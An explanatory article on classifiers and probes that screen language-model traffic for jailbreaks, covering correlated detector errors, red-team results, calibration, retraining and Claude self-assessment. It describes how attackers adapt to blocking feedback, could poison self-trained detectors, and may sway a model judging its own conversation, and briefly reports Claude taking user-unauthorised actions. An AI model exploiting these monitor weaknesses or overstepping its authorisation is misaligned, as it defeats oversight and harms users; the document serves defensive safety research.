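If two detectors each miss 2% of attacks, both miss 0.04% of attacks when their errors are independent, but 1.02% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. That correlation halves the reduction in missed attacks from adding the second detector.

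Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked seven safeguards on small open models, including two probes and an external classifier. They optimised the attacks against each safeguard separately and compared which harmful requests got through. As far as the test could detect, no pair of safeguards shared more failures than two separate runs of the same attack on an unprotected model. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered whatever the safeguard. The combined system was also weaker when attacked directly than the separate measurements had suggested.

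*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared pairs of models' written verdicts on whether statements are true with pairs of probes on the same models. Both members of a pair accepted the same false statement 13.3% of the time with written verdicts and 9.1% with probes. But the probes' errors were about as correlated (0.28) as those of the written verdicts (0.25), so the improvement came from better accuracy. Reading activations therefore doesn't by itself make errors independent. The study didn't pair a probe with a text classifier, the combination Anthropic used.

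### The final system

Anthropic's final system combines these designs. A probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to an external classifier. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a "shadow deployment", in which a system scores real conversations without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of all traffic, which was about one in every 110 exchanges that the probe had sent to the classifier.

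| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier | First cascade | Final system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model in the attack test | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Detectors | Haiku 3.5 and a smaller model | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 4.5 and a model a third of its size | Probe and Haiku 4.5 |
| Attack queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | about 198,000 |
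| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| Relative compute | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Production traffic flagged | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail.

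Only the change to an exchange classifier kept the training essentially fixed. The first cascade used newly trained classifiers and newer base models. The final system protected a different model and added a probe with the softmax-weighted loss, which is a training choice. Starting with the first cascade, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that answered more questions. Some of these changes probably made attackers more effective, so comparisons with the earlier systems are rough.

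The exact test used above gives a p-value of about 0.15 for the final system against the oldest one, and about 0.5 against the first cascade. Together, the three systems that read whole exchanges had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, which gives a p-value of about 0.045. This is somewhat better evidence for exchange classifiers, but the test still treats queries as independent and doesn't account for other differences between the systems.

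The new designs also explain little of the fall in false alarms. Anthropic reports that refusals of harmless queries fell 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 system to 0.05%. But a later version of the old two-classifier design already flagged only 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the drop came before the design changes. The final system flagged slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier or the first cascade.

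The compute saving is much more certain, because it doesn't depend on counting rare events. The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Better training alone couldn't have reduced the exchange classifier's compute use, but it did help make the probe accurate enough to take over most of the screening.

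## Selecting, calibrating and retraining a classifier

After choosing the examples, loss function and design, a developer still has to decide which trained version to deploy, where to set its threshold and when to retrain it. The first two decisions take little extra computation, but retraining is continuous work because attackers find new ways to disguise attacks and companies replace the models that their classifiers monitor.

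### Choosing one version from many

In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues picked the best of each probe's 100 random seeds by its error on a validation set, which they used for neither training nor the final test. They measured error as a weighted average:

error = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights

The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. The researchers wanted almost no false alarms on ordinary requests but could accept an occasional one on a security question that resembles an attack.

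Weights like these imply a view of how bad each mistake is. If a share π of real requests is harmful, a false alarm costs F and a missed attack costs M, the expected cost per request is:

(1 − π) · F · (false-positive rate) + π · M · (false-negative rate)

Weights of 50 and 5 match this formula when (1 − π) · F is ten times π · M. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a developer using these weights treats a missed attack as about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks a missed attack is worse than that should give misses more weight.

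The weight of 2 had no influence on which seed won, because the validation set had no hard negatives. It contained only ordinary short requests and short attacks, so the validation error was:

(50 · false-positive rate + 5 · false-negative rate) / 55

A seed that flagged 0.6% of ordinary requests and missed 9% of attacks would have an error of 1.36%. It would beat a seed that flagged 0.2% and missed 15%, which would have an error of 1.55%. How either seed handled harmless security questions would not affect the comparison.

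Choosing the seed that performed best on validation data, instead of the middle-ranked one, lowered test error by a median of 0.003 and a mean of 0.008 across the designs. Design mattered much more. With middle-ranked seeds, the best design had a test error of 0.025 and the linear probe with mean pooling had 0.064, a gap of 0.039. Kramár and colleagues conclude that developers should search for a better design before they tune seeds.

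This result compares the effect of architecture with that of random initialisation, not training data. In the same study, adding long inputs to the attention probe's training set lowered its error by about 0.012, four times the median gain from choosing a seed. The linear probe is also a weak baseline, since it missed 99% of the long attacks.

The best seed on the test set was often much better than the one the researchers had chosen. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the seeds' validation and test errors follow bell curves with a correlation of r, and the test errors have a standard deviation of s. The best of 100 seeds on validation data then beats the average test error by about:

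2.5 · r · s

Selection gains 2.5 standard deviations when the correlation is 1, but only 0.5 when it is 0.2, however many good seeds there are. The Gemini validation set contained no long inputs, multi-turn conversations or jailbreaks, and its ordinary requests excluded coding, while those in the test set were all about coding. The researchers deliberately kept the two sets different to avoid fitting thresholds to the test data, but they suggest that a better validation mixture might have led them to better seeds. Adding long inputs to a validation set should also take far less compute than training on them, because each finished probe processes them once, whereas training went through its data 1,000 times.

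The researchers preferred the rolling-window probe, which had an error of 2.64%, to a variant with an error of 2.50%, because the variant's results were much less certain. To compare designs, they repeatedly drew random samples from the trained seeds, picked the seed with the lowest validation error in each, and compared the selected seeds' test errors. The rolling-window probe beat the plain attention probe in more than 99.6% of these comparisons, but beat the AlphaEvolve probe in only 51%.

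### Setting the threshold

To calibrate a threshold, a developer chooses the share of harmless conversations the classifier may flag and finds the score that produces that share. For a rate of 0.1% on 100,000 harmless conversations, the threshold goes just below the 100th-highest score. The sample has to be large. With only 5,000 conversations, the top five scores determine the threshold, and the true false-positive rate could easily be from 0.03% to 0.2%. With 100,000, the range narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%.

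The choice of conversations matters as much as their number. WildChat, which Cunningham and colleagues used for their 0.1% limit, is public, so other researchers can repeat the measurement. But *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a collection of ChatGPT requests that automatic filters have screened for inappropriate content, which may remove some of the harmless requests most likely to cause false alarms. Real traffic better reflects what customers will experience, though it contains some unlabelled attacks and its content keeps changing. Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, so using the public data at least did not lead to an unexpectedly high refusal rate.

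Even real traffic from one use can be a poor guide to a classifier's false-positive rate in another. Kramár and colleagues used the same rule to set every probe's threshold on real requests unrelated to coding. The probes' false-positive rates on coding requests then ranged from 0.1% to 1.88%.

Miss rates are hard to compare when classifiers have different false-positive rates. The AlphaEvolve probe missed 9.74% of short attacks and flagged 0.1% of ordinary requests, while the rolling-window probe missed 8.58% and flagged 0.7%. If the scores for harmful and harmless items followed bell curves of equal width, raising the rolling-window probe's threshold until it also flagged 0.1% would make it miss about 23% of the attacks, far more than the AlphaEvolve probe. Comparing a classifier before and after retraining also requires matching the false-positive rates on the same harmless data.

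### How a fixed classifier falls behind

A classifier stays the same after release while attacks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

They then retrained the detector every week, adding new requests to the training set with labels from the detector itself. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with no human labels after the first month. This worked as well as weekly retraining with human labels for every earlier example. Since the detector's design stayed the same, the whole improvement came from training.

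The method works when jailbreaks change slowly. If the detector recognises a slightly altered version of a known jailbreak, retraining teaches it the new wording, which prepares it for the next alteration. But if an attack is completely new, the detector labels it harmless, and retraining on that label teaches it to let the attack through.

Piet and colleagues built a second system, which needs no training, to find new attacks. It separates a suspicious prompt into the disguise and the request inside it, puts the disguise around several known harmful requests, and checks whether the language model answers them. At a 1% false-positive rate, this system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while the self-trained detector missed 0.2%. But it found computer-optimised attacks unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts, because it raises too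 many false alarms to supply training labels automatically.

The self-trained detector's low miss rate probably overstates how well it would work against determined attackers. Many of the jailbreaks came from a public website, and the researchers sampled them for each day in proportion to users' votes, so popular ones came up repeatedly. They also assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector. An attacker who knew about the weekly retraining could send many disguised requests, and each one the detector missed would enter the training set as a harmless example.

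### Finding and labelling failures

People have to label the failures that a classifier cannot recognise by itself, but harm is so rare that labelling random traffic wastes nearly all their time. In the earlier example of 100 harmful requests among 10 million, a random sample of 1,000 requests contains 0.01 harmful ones on average, while a sample of 1,000 flagged requests, at a 0.1% false-positive rate, contains about nine.

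Active learning, which Markov and colleagues used for content moderation in 2022, uses the classifier's scores to choose which items to label. A common rule is to choose items that score close to the threshold, where the classifier is least certain. Labeling these items helps correct false alarms and near misses, but the rule never selects a harmful request that scores close to zero. The chosen items also differ from typical traffic, so a developer needs a separate random sample to estimate error rates.

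Harmful conversations that the classifier confidently labels harmless have to be found in other ways. Outside researchers can report them. Anthropic, for example, invites researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. A company can also check old conversations with a stronger detector, if it has kept them.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case where this second look was needed. A setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging for contractors' conversations, so nobody could review what the classifiers had flagged. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5, prompted to look for harmful biological content, to check every message people had sent in the raw transcripts. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's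 own teams and 378 from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Anthropic also looks for missed harm with the self-assessment that Zhang and colleagues describe. After each response, the system adds a short hidden instruction. Claude then reports, with a one-sentence reason, whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. The system reuses its stored computation for the conversation instead of processing the text again.

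Although this resembles a prompted classifier, Anthropic trained Claude for the task. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, training had two stages. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to write example assessments, and Claude learned to reproduce them. The loss covered only the assessment, so Claude was not learning to imitate the harmful requests or answers that preceded it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for using the right format, for correctly identifying harm, its category, its subcategory and any refusal, and for giving a priority score close to the stronger model's.

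The finished method adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run Claude. Its accuracy depends heavily on the size of the model. In a test of four model sizes at a 1% false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of harmful conversations and the largest caught 96%. Specific training examples mattered less. When the researchers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, detection of the removed category hardly fell, and Claude still caught at least 80% of the fraud. A large model can apparently apply a general understanding of harm to categories missing from its training data for this task.

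Self-assessment stopped only about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, lowering attackers' success rate from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes this to attackers seeing which attempts the system blocks and trying something else. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) raises another possibility. A prompt that gets a model to help with something harmful may also get it to judge the conversation acceptable, while a small separate classifier is at least isolated from whatever influenced the main model. Both explanations could be true, and the success rates alone can't distinguish them.

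Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, where attackers get no feedback. Every night it groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several serious flags in one day to its safety team. Grouping makes a 1% false-positive rate more tolerable. If false alarms were independent, an account with 20 harmless conversations in a day would have about one chance in 1,000 of collecting three or more flags. In practice, false alarms will cluster in the accounts of people such as security researchers, whose work repeatedly looks suspicious. Anthropic can add a list of their approved targets to the instruction so that Claude flags only attacks on other targets.

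Since June 2026, Anthropic has used self-assessment to find large-scale misuse that its other methods missed. In one case, an API customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment exposed a group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate scams in which the fraudster first wins the victim's trust. It has also flagged attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to train other models, and cases in which Claude took actions that a user had not authorised.

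Zhang and colleagues also credit self-assessment with helping to improve Anthropic's other classifiers. Any harmful conversation that self-assessment flags but a trained classifier passes is a confident miss, which active learning overlooks. Once someone has checked the label, the conversation can become a training example. But Claude learned to make these assessments from another model, so it will probably miss any kind of harm that model fails to recognise, and a classifier trained on Claude's findings may miss it too.

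### Responding quickly to new jailbreaks

A company that has just found a new jailbreak may have only one or two examples of it. Peng and colleagues studied how well a classifier can learn from so few. They had a language model summarise the strategy behind each observed jailbreak and write new attacks in the same style for other harmful requests, producing 1,000 for each type of attack. They used these variants, along with harmless requests, to update the system's defences.

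The test covered six types of attack, including encoding, gradual escalation and prompts filled with examples of harmful answers. For each type, the researchers tested new attacks like the observed ones as well as altered versions, such as a request in a different code. They compared five ways of using the same examples:

- fine-tuning an external classifier, Llama Guard 2
- adding the most similar examples to that classifier's prompt
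- training a simple classifier on a numerical summary of each prompt
- writing text patterns that block matching prompts
- adding a protective instruction to the end of each user's prompt

Fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each attack type, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for similar attacks and more than 15 for altered ones. Text patterns cut the rate by a factor of more than 15 for similar attacks but lost much more of their benefit on altered ones. All five methods learned from the same examples, so the type of detector mattered. The training set also mattered. Generating more variants of each jailbreak greatly improved the fine-tuned classifier. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped it substantially but had inconsistent effects on the other methods.

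After fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues reset the threshold to keep the original refusal rate, and refusals on the WildChat test rose only slightly, so the gain did not come simply from flagging more prompts. However, the harmless training examples also came from WildChat, which they acknowledge partly explains the result. Refusals might rise more on other kinds of traffic.

The experiments also assume that a company can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered. The sooner it does so, the more protection rapid response gives. Rapid response may stop an attacker who needs weeks of reliable answers, but it comes too late if one answer is enough. Anthropic later included the effectiveness of jailbreak rapid response in its assessment of the safeguards required by ASL-3, its standard for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

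*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) detects new attacks by looking for inputs that differ from the classifier's training data, then updates the classifier on them. It identified 96% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks in a test built from ten attack methods. It needed a median of two updates to block every attack, half as many as Llama Guard needed with the same kind of continual training.

### Checking a retrained classifier

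Training a classifier on new attacks can make it worse at what it did before. Classifiers that learn to stop the latest attacks can differ in how much of their earlier ability they keep. After adapting, AdaptiveGuard had an F1 score of 85% on familiar data, compared with 80% for Llama Guard.

A developer can check for such losses with a fixed collection of old attacks, hard negatives and ordinary requests that never enters the training set. Retraining shifts the scores, so the developer needs to recalibrate the threshold before comparing the new version with the old one. The developer also needs separate results for each group, since an average can hide the loss of one ability. Each group has to be large, because a version that catches all 200 examples of an old attack could still have a true miss rate as high as 1.5%.

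Unlike old test data, a shadow deployment measures how the new version handles current customers' requests before it can block any of them. Anthropic used one for its final cascade.

### Retraining for a new model

A probe also needs retraining when the company replaces the model it monitors. Its weights apply to particular numbers in that model's activations. If one model represents each token with 3,584 numbers and its successor uses 5,120, the old probe can't run. Even if the counts match, the numbers may mean different things, because each model learns its own way of representing text.

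When a new model replaces the old one, the developer can usually keep the labelled examples. The developer runs the new model on them, saves the activations, trains a new probe and calibrates its threshold again. If the probe also reads answers, the developer may have to generate new answers, because the new model may write differently. An external classifier reads only text, so it can monitor the new model without retraining, although a change in writing style could affect its accuracy.

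A more capable model can call for a different threshold even if the classifier works as well as before, because each missed attack may give the attacker more help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, the company kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5 but chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, where the new model was stronger. It accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests while it worked on their robustness and false-positive rate. It had also updated the safeguards to cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, though they still triggered more readily than those on Claude Opus 5. New training examples, a different threshold or a new design could each have produced that reduction.
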